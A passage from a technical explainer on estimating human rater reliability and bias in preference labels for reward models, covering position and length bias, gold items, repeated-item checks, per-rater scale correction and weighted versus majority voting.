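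Internal consistency is a partial check on reliability that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Qian and colleagues fitted a β-type model to language-model judges and found that the estimated reliabilities closely tracked how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer could apply the same check to human raters who see all three pairs. It would catch a rater who clicks at random but miss one who always picks the longest answer, because that rule never produces a cycle.

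Even a perfectly fitted model estimates only how closely a rater follows the group. Yu and colleagues call their version of β sensitivity to the consensus and warn against reading it as overall quality. In their example, a coding expert and two generalists compare a terse, correct answer with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert picks the correct answer 62% of the time, and each generalist picks it 15% of the time. The correct answer therefore wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons, and collecting more labels increases confidence in the wrong result. Reliability weights can't represent this disagreement because all three judges have the same sensitivity in the example. Yu and colleagues add terms for each judge's systematic departures from the consensus, which reveal the expert's disagreement. Establishing that the expert is right still requires evidence from outside the labels,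 such as the result of running the code.

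## Measuring bias and differences in scale use

The two generalists in the coding example make the same mistake for the same reason, and measuring agreement between raters cannot detect a mistake they share. The earlier calculation with Ana, Ben and Cleo shows how far off the estimates can then be. Ana is right on 90% of pairs, and Ben and Cleo are each right on 60%.

Suppose Ben and Cleo both lean toward long answers. Each is still right on 60% of pairs, but they tend to be right and wrong on the same ones. Both are right on 45% of pairs and both are wrong on 25%, whereas independent errors would give 36% and 16%. Their agreement rises from 52% to 70%, while Ana, who doesn't share the habit, still agrees with each of them on 58% of pairs. The product of Ben's and Cleo's edges therefore appears to be 0.40 instead of 0.04, and the other two products stay at 0.16. These products yield the earlier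 estimates of 63% for Ana and 82% each for Ben and Cleo.

The best rater now looks like the worst, and collecting more labels would only make the wrong figures more precise. The error also affects the estimated answers. When Ben and Cleo agree and Ana dissents, a Dawid-Skene model with these accuracies gives Ben and Cleo's choice a 92% probability of being correct, but Ana is right in 83% of those cases. The error can't be detected from the labels, because three unknown edges can match these three agreement rates exactly.

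A fourth rater, Dana, would provide a partial check. She is right 80% of the time and makes her mistakes independently. If all four raters made mistakes independently, multiplying the edge products for Ana and Dana and for Ben and Cleo would give the same result as multiplying those for Ana and Ben and for Cleo and Dana, since both calculations use the same four edges. Here the first result is 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.192 and the second is 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019, so at least two raters share errors. But a habit shared by Ana and Dana would cause a similar mismatch, so we can't tell from the labels which two raters to distrust.

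If all the raters share the habit, even the mismatch can disappear. In the choice model, suppose each rater's length bias b_j is the same multiple k of her reliability β_j. Ignoring position, she picks A with probability σ(β_j·(Δq + k·Δf)). An unbiased rater with the same reliability who judged answers by quality plus k times length would pick A with the same probability. Ordinary labels can therefore show that one rater favors length more than another, but not how much the whole group favors it. To measure that, a developer needs outside knowledge of which answer is better, or a feature such as position that can change while the answers stay the same.

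### Bias terms in a pairwise model

Bugakova and colleagues proposed a model called factorBT, which gives each rater her own reaction to known irrelevant features:

P(rater j picks A) = g_j·σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − g_j)·σ(r_j·x)

Here g_j is the share of comparisons in which the rater judges the items themselves. In the rest, she responds only to the feature x, which is 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The strength and direction of her reaction is r_j. With several features, the model sums one such term for each. Maximum likelihood fits the scores and the reactions together.

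For example, suppose a rater with g = 0.7 and a reaction of 2 to the first position compares two answers one unit apart. She picks the better one 78% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. At a gap of 4 units, the figures are 95% and 72%. By contrast, the choice model adds position to the quality gap inside a single logistic function, so a moderate lean toward one position hardly matters once the gap is large. Developers can tell which description fits by checking whether their raters still favour one position when one answer is clearly better.

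An older approach was to find biased raters and throw out their labels. Bugakova and colleagues object that this wastes good labels from people who are biased only when tired or confused. They tested factorBT on the reading-difficulty comparisons that Chen and colleagues had used for Crowd-BT, adding simulated raters who always chose the first text. Of the methods tested, only factorBT stayed stable as the number of simulated raters rose to equal the number of real ones. It was also the most accurate before they added simulated raters, which suggests that the real raters had some position bias.

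A second test had raters compare pages of search results on a crowdsourcing platform owned by Yandex, the search company where the researchers worked. In one dataset, 194 raters compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's. Google should clearly win, but raters could recognise the page design and favour the company running the platform. When the researchers added raters who always chose whichever page was shown first, only factorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model kept Google ahead throughout.

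FactorBT performed worse on another dataset, where Yandex had the better page. Half of the added raters always picked the first page, and half always picked Yandex. Both factorBT and Crowd-BT found the right winner, but Crowd-BT appeared more stable even though it has no bias terms. The researchers leave this for further study. One likely reason is that the raters who always picked Yandex were always right in this dataset. Crowd-BT would estimate their reliability as high, while factorBT could attribute their votes to bias.

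Estimates for individual raters are also rough. In a simulation where the data followed factorBT exactly and each rater gave 40 labels, the estimated reactions correlated with the true ones at only about 0.5, compared with 0.92 for the item scores. Length is a further difficulty because, unlike position, it is fixed for each answer. If every rater leans toward long answers, the model can fit the labels about equally well by giving long answers higher scores.

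### Swapping the order

A developer can measure position bias by showing the same pair in both orders. In the choice model, only the position term keeps its sign when the answers swap places, so the other terms cancel when the log-odds of picking the first answer in each order are added. The sum is 2c, and the developer can calculate it without knowing which answer is better. The rater in the earlier example, whose position bias was 0.2, picks the first answer 55% of the time in either order. The log-odds of 55% are 0.2, so the sum is 0.4, and half of that is her bias.

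It takes less labeling to show each pair once, in random order, and count how often each rater picks the first answer. A rater who always clicks the left button stands out within ten comparisons. A smaller bias, one that raises the share of first-answer picks from 50% to 55%, takes about 800 comparisons to detect reliably, more than four times as many as the average MultiPref rater completed.

Swapping the order is easier with language models, which don't remember the first showing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models used as judges, presented each comparison in both orders. When judging relevance, the models chose whichever option came first both times in 17.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2.9%.

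The evidence on human position bias is weaker. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset with randomised positions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. But if the positions were randomised after people had judged the answers, the human figure would be close to 50% even if the raters were biased. Even if the raters saw the random order themselves, opposite biases would cancel out in the total. Neither this 50% figure nor the lopsided total mentioned earlier for HelpSteer2-Preference reliably estimates any individual's position bias.

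### Length and tone

When two answers are equally long, the length term in the choice model is zero. On these pairs, a rater who always picks the longer answer has to choose almost at random. A developer can identify her by comparing how often she agrees with other raters on equal-length pairs and on other pairs. Measuring how strongly length sways a rater who does read the answers requires pairs that differ in length, with the better answer longer in some and shorter by the same amount in others.

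Consider a rater with a reliability of 1 and a bias of 0.5 per extra hundred words, and two answers one unit apart in quality. She picks the better answer 88% of the time if it is 200 words longer and 50% if it is 200 words shorter. The log-odds of these choices are 2 and 0. The effect of quality is half their sum and the effect of length is half their difference, so both effects are 1.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks, instructing it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. But that document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length.

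The researchers then reversed the length difference. If an excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker document paired with it had 1,000, they generated a new weaker document of about 3,000 words at the same quality setting. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the original versions of these pairs, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

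Yang and colleagues interpret the drop by assuming that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. Under these assumptions, length contributed 13.3 points (half the drop) to the original advantage over chance, and everything else contributed the remaining 7.0 points. Length was therefore associated with about two thirds of the advantage, and everything else with about a third (interval 6% to 57%).

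This doesn't mean that two thirds of the advantage was bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and so be more useful. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the weaker document, although the researchers kept the same instructions. The result does show that these lawyers' preferences would have been a poor guide to the intended quality levels if length had not been correlated with quality.

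The size of the length difference mattered less than its direction. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time when the two differed least in length and 65.7% when they differed most, with slightly higher rates in between. The choice model's bias term grows in proportion to the number of extra words, which would predict a steeper rise. A term that depends only on which document is longer might fit these raters better.

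Other figures are simple counts, which provide weaker evidence about cause. In *PRIMEAPE*, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where the longer one won 85.6% of relevance comparisons. Without a set of pairs in which the shorter response is known to be better, that figure could reflect a habit of choosing longer responses, real differences in relevance, or both. In the same benchmark, on pairs that people had rated as ties, the language models that picked a winner chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. Using ties holds quality roughly constant, but only as the human raters judged it, so any length bias of their own would carry over into the result.

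Neither study measured tone. A developer could test it with the reversal design by having an editor make the weaker answer sound confident and the stronger one sound tentative, without changing any factual claims. But tone is harder to separate from quality. "This drug is safe for you" and "this drug is probably safe for you" make different claims, and the hedged one is more accurate when the evidence is weak. The test would have to use statements whose certainty is already established.

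### Gold items

Gold items, comparisons with a known right answer, would quickly settle the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo. On a hundred of them, Ana would get about 90 right and the other two about 60 each, with chance moving each score by three to five. That is enough to overturn the estimates of 63% and 82% that came from agreement. (Developers can also use gold items to detect drift over time, which a later section covers.)

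Gold items, which are comparisons with a known answer, are harder to find for preference labels than for image labels because many pairs have no clear winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require the answer to be certain, since an item that divides careful raters can't be used to identify careless ones. Gold items must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will notice them and take special care. The paper recommends a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

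To find candidates at scale, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain (its predicted preference is furthest from 50%). Human experts can then filter them. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

The study compared real gold items with the attention checks common in surveys, which tell the participant to select a particular option. It recruited 90 people through the platform Prolific. Raters who got every gold item right were more accurate on ordinary items than raters who missed at least one, and this difference was larger for real gold items than for attention checks. This makes sense because a person who skims the text may still notice an explicit instruction.

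But accuracy on the ordinary items presumably means agreement with the dataset's own labels, so the experiment tests for inattention more than for shared bias. The selection method has the same weakness. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will make its most confident predictions on pairs where one answer is much longer, and will label the longer one as better. Ben and Cleo would easily pass a test made of such pairs. To detect their bias, a developer needs gold items in which the shorter answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a calculation error in the longer one.

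The most obvious pairs also reveal little about how well a rater can tell apart responses of similar quality. At a quality gap of 8, raters with reliabilities of 1 and 0.5 are both right at least 98% of the time. A useful set of gold items would include some pairs with smaller gaps, even though their correct answers are less certain.

### Repeated items, expert checks and pay

Another way to check raters is to give them some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared this self-consistency check with the usual practice of having an expert judge a sample of each rater's pairs. In their model, as in BBQ, the rater reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater picks A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A, so even she won't always side with the majority.

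Their formula for agreement with an expert extends the one for two raters. If p_e is the probability that the expert picks A, then

2 × agreement − 1 = η × average of (2p − 1)(2p_e − 1)

When most pairs are close, the average is small and agreement is weak evidence about η. If p is 0.7 and p_e is 0.8 on every pair, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 62% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 59.6% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 4,500 checks.

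For repeated items, the formula is

2 × match rate − 1 = η × (1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a careful rater guesses afresh on the second showing. In some of their simulations the researchers set δ to 0.02. The fully careful rater then matches herself 99% of the time and the less careful one 89%, and about 60 repeated pairs would separate them. The self-consistency check has the advantage whenever 1 − δ exceeds the average in the expert formula.

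Liu and colleagues calculated the best that any expert check could do on real preference datasets. They used preference models to estimate p and assumed that the inspector could use these estimates. On three of the four datasets, the inspector would still need to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. For someone who labels a thousand pairs a week, this could mean rechecking a few hundred. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks. Self-consistency did better than this ideal expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the closest preferences.

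The advantage depends on δ being small, and people may be less consistent than that. The match rate in the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 68%, so η × (1 − δ) is 0.36. The participants may have been careful but unsettled in their preferences, with δ near 0.64, or they may have been careless, and we can't tell which from the retest. (The section on disagreement discusses whether an unsettled rater has a preference to report.) If δ is 0.64, separating the two raters in the example would take about 1,900 repeated pairs.

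The second half of the study examines how to pay raters when the company sees only the results of such checks. The benchmark is what the company would gain if it could observe η directly. If the company pays a bonus for passing a threshold, the shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n·ln n), where n is the number of checked pairs. If pay rises linearly with the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract improves faster. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus and 4 under linear pay. The bonus does worse because a more precise test lets the rater reduce her effort until she is just safely above the threshold.

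The researchers prove these results and illustrate them with simulations. They assume that the rater dislikes risk, can choose any level of care, and applies the same level to every pair. The company must also know enough about her costs to predict how she will respond to a contract. If the rater were indifferent to risk, linear pay would close the gap completely with any number of checks.

The model also assumes that a rater either reads carefully or flips a coin, but a real rater can follow a rule, such as always picking the longer answer. If she is paid for matching her own earlier labels, this rule earns her the full amount, and it takes less effort than reading and is more consistent. A developer who pays for self-consistency therefore needs another check that this rater would fail. The table shows what five kinds of rater would score on four tests, assuming that answer order is random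 on the gold items and that any mistakes on repeated pairs are independent.

| Rater | Repeats her choice, same order | Repeats her choice, order swapped | Right on gold items, longer answer better | Right on gold items, shorter answer better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, right 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
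| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads carefully but reverses the buttons | 82% | 82% | 10% | 10% |

Only the last column identifies the rater who picks by length, and it doesn't distinguish random clicking from always clicking the first response. Swapping the order of the responses when a pair is repeated distinguishes those two behaviors without requiring more labels.

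### Raters who use the scale differently

Two raters who agree on which response is better in every pair can still be calibrated differently. On a slider from 1 to 100, one may keep all her ratings between 40 and 60 while the other uses the whole range, or one may give higher ratings overall.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for them by fitting a straight line for each rater. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first gives each answer a score r, and the rater's own score is then modelled as

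rater's score = slope_j × r + offset_j + noise

The slope is how many points rater j adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset is her baseline. With only a few ratings per person, separate lines would mostly fit noise. PEBS therefore pulls each rater's slope toward the population mean:

corrected slope_j = ω_j × own slope_j + (1 − ω_j) × mean slope

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V_j is the variance of this rater's estimated slope due to chance. V_j falls as she gives more ratings and as the reward scores of the answers she rates vary more. To estimate τ², Raj subtracts the average V_j from the variance of the fitted slopes and replaces a negative result with zero. Raj treats offsets the same way, using their own variances.

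In the PRISM data, offsets varied between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the noise in a single rating was about 23.5 points. A rater with six ratings gets an ω of 0.56 for her offset. If those ratings put her 20 points above the average baseline, PEBS moves her estimated baseline up by 11 points. With 144 ratings, the most anyone gave, ω would be 0.97 and the correction would be 19 points.

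Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings held out from the fit. A single line for everybody gave a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which on their own reduced the error by 7.46%. The offsets don't need a working reward model to help, since knowing that someone usually gives high scores helps to predict their next one. The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Age, region, education and politics did not usefully predict a rater's line, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

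The correction left pair accuracy unchanged at 0.6834, as it had to. For two answers A and B judged by the same rater, the difference between the corrected scores is

(slope × r_A + offset) − (slope × r_B + offset) = slope × (r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels when two answers' scores are compared, and multiplying by a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not affect the measured accuracy.) For the same reason, PEBS can't correct a reward model that prefers the longer of two answers when the shorter one is better.

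The slope does change the Bradley-Terry probability, which depends on how far apart the scores are. The average loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This seems inconsistent with the formula, because a rater's offset cancels out of every comparison she makes. The cancellation also means that the largest part of the PRISM gain has little bearing on ordinary preference training, where each rater compares two answers and training uses only which one she preferred. Offsets matter when a developer compares one person's score with another's, and slopes also matter when training uses the strength of a preference.

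A rater's slope depends on how well her scores track the reward model's as well as on how she uses the scale. It equals the correlation between the two sets of scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of her scores divided by that of the reward model's. Suppose the reward scores have a standard deviation of 1. A rater whose scores correlate perfectly with the reward and have a standard deviation of 5 has a slope of 5. So does a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 but a correlation of only 0.2. PEBS gives both raters the same correction, even though the first compresses the scale and the second is unreliable or has different tastes.

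Raj also ran a reinforcement learning test on PRISM, with a policy based on Qwen-2.5-7B. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had drifted to a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point. Training on the corrected reward remained stable, and a separate judge scored its results 2.16 points higher. This may be due to the reward's smaller scale rather than the per-rater information, because multiplying a reward by a smaller slope has much the same effect as increasing the penalty for drifting, which can prevent a collapse by itself. A run with the uncorrected reward multiplied by one constant would show whether the differences between raters contributed anything.

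The method failed on some base models in a test with HelpSteer2. Because that dataset doesn't identify its raters, Raj treated its five scoring scales, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence scores by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. In both failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every answer, which leaves little information for fitting a slope, though Raj doesn't say this was the cause. Training those two models on verbosity instead restored the improvement on coherence but made the predictions of verbosity worse. On actual raters, in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings, the method improved predictions with all three reward models tested, including one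 built on Llama.

The correction barely helped on MultiPref, however, where raters choose from a few ordered options instead of moving a slider. Raj's formula predicted that it would reduce error by 18%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. The formula assumes normally distributed ratings, and ratings limited to a few options don't fit that assumption. Even on PRISM, the correction made predictions worse for 392 raters, or 28.1%. Results varied most among raters with few ratings, because the method pulls their estimates hardest toward the average, including those of the few who really do use the scale unusually.

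## Weighted votes compared with majority vote

A developer who has estimated each rater's accuracy can use the estimates to weight the raters' votes when several of them label the same pair. A majority vote counts all raters equally and needs no estimates. Weighted voting is better in theory, but in practice the difference is often small, and badly chosen weights can give worse results than a majority vote.

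### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each member is right with the same probability p and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority vote becomes more accurate with every two members who join. As the group grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it.

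To see why, take an odd number of voters and add two. The new voters can change the result only if the majority is a single vote. In that case, the other votes cancel out and one voter decides. The chance that this voter is wrong and both new voters are right is (1 − p)p². The chance that this voter is right and both new voters are wrong is p(1 − p)². Corrections are therefore more common than new mistakes exactly when p is above one half.

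If raters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 41 about 90%. But raters who are usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of pair, and on those pairs adding raters makes the majority less accurate. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* preferred the excellent document only 43.7% of the time when the weaker one was longer. If the excellent document really was better and the lawyers erred independently, a majority of three would pick it 41% of the time and a majority of 11 only 33%.

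Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally accurate. When raters differ, a majority can be less accurate than its best member.

### The log-odds weight

Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the votes if raters err independently and the developer knows their accuracies. Assume that answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Rater j votes for A with probability p_j if A is better, and with probability 1 − p_j if B is better. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by p_j/(1 − p_j), and her vote for B divides them by the same number. Independence means that we can multiply the factors for all the raters, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

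ln(odds that A is better) = (sum of w_j over votes for A) − (sum of w_j over votes for B)

w_j = ln(p_j/(1 − p_j))

The rule is to choose A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions. The log-odds weight w_j is 0 for a rater who guesses, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, 1.10 at 75% and 2.20 at 90%. It is negative for a rater who is usually wrong, so a vote from someone who has mixed up the buttons counts for the other answer.

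Ana, Ben and Cleo, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and independent errors, show how much the weights can matter. A majority vote is right in three cases:

- all three are right (32.4% of pairs)
- Ana and exactly one of the others are right (43.2%)
- Ben and Cleo are right and Ana is wrong (3.6%)

Majority vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time. In the weighted vote, Ana's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two's combined 0.81, so the result always follows her and is right 90% of the time. Ben's and Cleo's votes affect only how confident we should be in the result. The chosen answer has a 95% chance of being better when both agree with Ana, 90% when they split and 80% when both disagree with her. Overruling her would take six raters as accurate as Ben, all voting against her.

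The weight needs a correction if a rater's accuracy depends on which answer is better. For this case, Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, derive the best rule, which gives each rater a separate weight for each possible vote. The rater in the earlier example, who leans toward the first position, had factors of 2.25 for a "first" label and 6 for a "second" label, so her weights are 0.81 and 1.79. If one position is more likely to hold the better answer, the rule also adds the log-odds of that to the total. Randomising the order of the answers makes this term zero.

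### When the raters are similar

With three raters who are all right more than half the time, weighting changes the result only if the best rater's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two's odds. Ana's odds are 9 and the product of the other two's is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so her vote decides the result. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the best rater's odds are 4 and the product is 5.4, so the weighted vote and the majority vote always agree, and both are right 82.6% of the time. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when the log-odds rule coincides with a simple majority, either of the whole group or of its most competent members, which in the first example means Ana alone.

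Weighting helps more when the number of raters is even, because the weights can break ties. For example, four raters with accuracies of 0.85, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.65 split two against two on 21% of pairs. A majority vote that settles these ties by a coin toss is right 84.6% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 88.6% of the time. The whole gain comes from the tied pairs. This matters for a dataset like MultiPref, which has four labels per pair.

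Tests on real labels have found modest gains. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared methods on 19 crowdsourced datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the breed of a dog. Majority vote was right on 81.96% of items on average and the Dawid-Skene model on 83.09%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the nine existing methods had a higher average than majority vote, but only GLAD's advantage was significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that majority vote is hard to beat when items have five or more labels and most workers are good. Their introduction describes most other methods as worse than majority vote, which these averages don't support.

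The Dawid-Skene model did poorly on some datasets because it had too few labels per rater. In one, people sorted music clips into ten genres, so each rater's confusion matrix had 90 free numbers, but the average rater had given only 67 labels. The problem is milder for preference labels with two options, which need only two numbers per rater. Li and colleagues' method uses one number per rater and sets a minimum weight so that every rater's labels count. It reached 83.52% and was significantly better than majority vote.

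Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, found a similar pattern on six datasets. Models with terms for rater ability and item difficulty gave the best labels on four of them, but by small margins over the next-best method. On one image dataset with about 51 labels per item, majority vote was already right 99.2% of the time, so there were few errors for weighting to correct. All these tasks have fairly objective answers. Weighting may have more room to improve on majority vote for close preference pairs with three or four labels, but those pairs also give less evidence about each rater.

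### The cost of estimating the weights

The 90% figure for Ana, Ben and Cleo assumes the developer knows their accuracies exactly. Noisy estimates can make a weighted vote worse than a majority vote, particularly when raters are similarly accurate. If three raters are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. Suppose one of them gets all ten gold items right and the other two get seven each. The formula then gives her an infinite weight, so she alone decides every pair and accuracy falls to 75%.

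*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyzes how much such errors can harm the weighted vote. It first bounds the vote's error when the weights are exact. If Φ is the sum of (p_j − 1/2)·w_j over the n raters, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2). Ana adds 0.88 to Φ and Ben adds 0.04, so by this measure she is worth about 22 raters like him.

Now suppose that the developer estimates each accuracy from m gold items. If all the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound becomes

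chance of a wrong result ≤ δ + exp(−(2Φ − εn)²/(8Φ))

as long as εn is below 2Φ. For 20 raters who are each right 75% of the time, the bound with exact weights is 6%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it rises to 21%. Guaranteeing even that precision takes a great many gold items. The theorem asks for about 42,000 per rater, and a more realistic approximation still gives about 4,900.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a vote can be correct with much rougher weights. In simulations with five raters, Berend and Kontorovich compared weighting each rater by the log-odds of their observed accuracy with a cruder weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. The cruder weight never becomes infinite, and it is close to proportional to the log-odds weight for raters near 50%. In one setting, the log-odds weights were better once each rater had been tested on about 13 items. In another, where the raters'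 true accuracies were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this took about 60 items per rater.

The researchers also prove that no rule for turning test results into votes is best for every possible set of accuracies. A best rule does exist if the developer knows how accuracy varies among raters. With a Beta(α, β) prior and k right answers on m gold items, the weight is

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k))

With the Beta(15, 5) prior from the earlier example, a rater who gets nine of ten gold items right has a weight of 1.39, compared with 2.20 without the prior. A rater who gets all ten right has a weight of 1.61 instead of infinity. In the simulations with evenly spread accuracies, this rule did best at every number of test items.

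A weighted vote can end up close to a majority vote if the weighting scheme gives raters nearly equal weights. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a labelling system that raises a rater's weight each time they agree with the consensus and lowers it each time they disagree, up to a fixed cap. The weight of anyone who agrees more often than not rises to the cap and stays near it, so a rater who agrees 60% of the time counts almost as much as one who agrees 95% of the time.

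Plenty of data doesn't help if the model of the raters is wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) contrasts two cases. In one, a few experts work among many spammers, and the Dawid-Skene model identifies the experts, while majority vote lets the spammers outvote them. In the other, some workers are experts on only one type of item. The model gives them most of the weight on every item and mislabels the other type, while majority vote performs well. A developer who pools coding and medical questions could have the same problem, since a programmer's weight would also apply to questions about drug doses.

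### When raters share errors

Shared errors weaken both kinds of vote. In the earlier case where Ben and Cleo both lean toward long answers, the majority is right 72% of the time instead of 79.2%. The Dawid-Skene weights don't improve on this, because they treat Ben and Cleo as the better judges. No rater outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote gives the same result as the majority vote.

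With more raters, a weighted vote can be less accurate than a majority vote. Suppose three careful raters are each right 70% of the time, independently, and two others always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. A majority vote of all five is right 72% of the time. Because the two length-followers always agree, a Dawid-Skene model estimates that they are nearly infallible, so the weighted vote follows them and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of only the three careful raters would be right 78% of the time.

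Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges doesn't necessarily eliminate the errors of a voting rule that assumes judges are independent. In one of their theorems, every judge is right more often than not, but on some items the judges tend to vote together and occasionally are all wrong. A rule that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges vote.

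They also tested votes by six language models on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. Their alternative models add a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together, and in the more flexible version these terms can depend on the true label.

| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
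| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Pair terms, same for both true labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Pair terms that depend on the true label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Weighting added one to three percentage points over a majority vote, and modelling the dependence between judges added another seven or eight. These judges were language models, which may share more mistakes than people do. Some of the benefit also wouldn't carry over to preference labels. Judges might agree more strongly about toxic comments than about harmless ones, in which case strong agreement helps predict the label. In a comparison with randomised order, "first is better" and "second is better" are symmetric, so apart from position bias, the strength of agreement can't indicate which answer is better. Pair terms could still prevent two raters with the same habit from being counted as independent.

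### Choosing a label, softening it or scaling its loss

The developer also has to decide how to use the result of a weighted vote. Suppose Ana prefers answer A and the other two raters prefer B, which gives A an 80% chance of being better. Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The developer can use the 80% in three ways.

| Use of the weights | Training loss for the pair | Value of d with the lowest loss |
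|---|---|---|
| Choose the label | −log σ(d) | No limit |
| Set a soft label | −0.8·log σ(d) − 0.2·log σ(−d) | 1.39 |
| Scale the loss | −0.8·log σ(d) | No limit |

Choosing a single label discards the uncertainty, so the pair counts as much as one on which all three raters agreed. A soft label keeps the uncertainty and gives the reward model a finite target, the score difference at which it predicts A with probability 80%. Multiplying the loss by 0.8 reduces the pair's influence relative to other pairs, but training still pushes the two scores apart without a finite target, even though the answers may be close. The strength-weighted loss that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried on HelpSteer2-Preference also scales the loss, but uses the raters' stated strength of preference instead of their reliability.

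A soft label can mislead in a different way, because a high probability that one answer is better doesn't mean it is much better. If three raters who are each right 95% of the time all prefer A, the odds that A is better are 6,859 to 1. The target for d is then 8.8, even if A is only slightly better. Using the share of votes as the soft label avoids inflating the odds, but a share based on only three or four votes is a very rough estimate.

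Wullschleger and colleagues trained image, text and music classifiers on crowdsourced labels and compared several methods with majority labels. Soft labels based on vote shares did fairly well on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. No method was significantly better than majority labels on both F1 and calibration. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for each method, and tuning can change such results substantially.

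### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses rater reliability to choose labels and to scale the loss. RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, and the next section gives reasons to doubt this. The method works in three steps.

1. RGPO reduces each person's label to "first", "second" or "tie" and fits a Dawid-Skene model with these three options. The most probable option becomes the pair's label, and RGPO drops the pair if that option is a tie.
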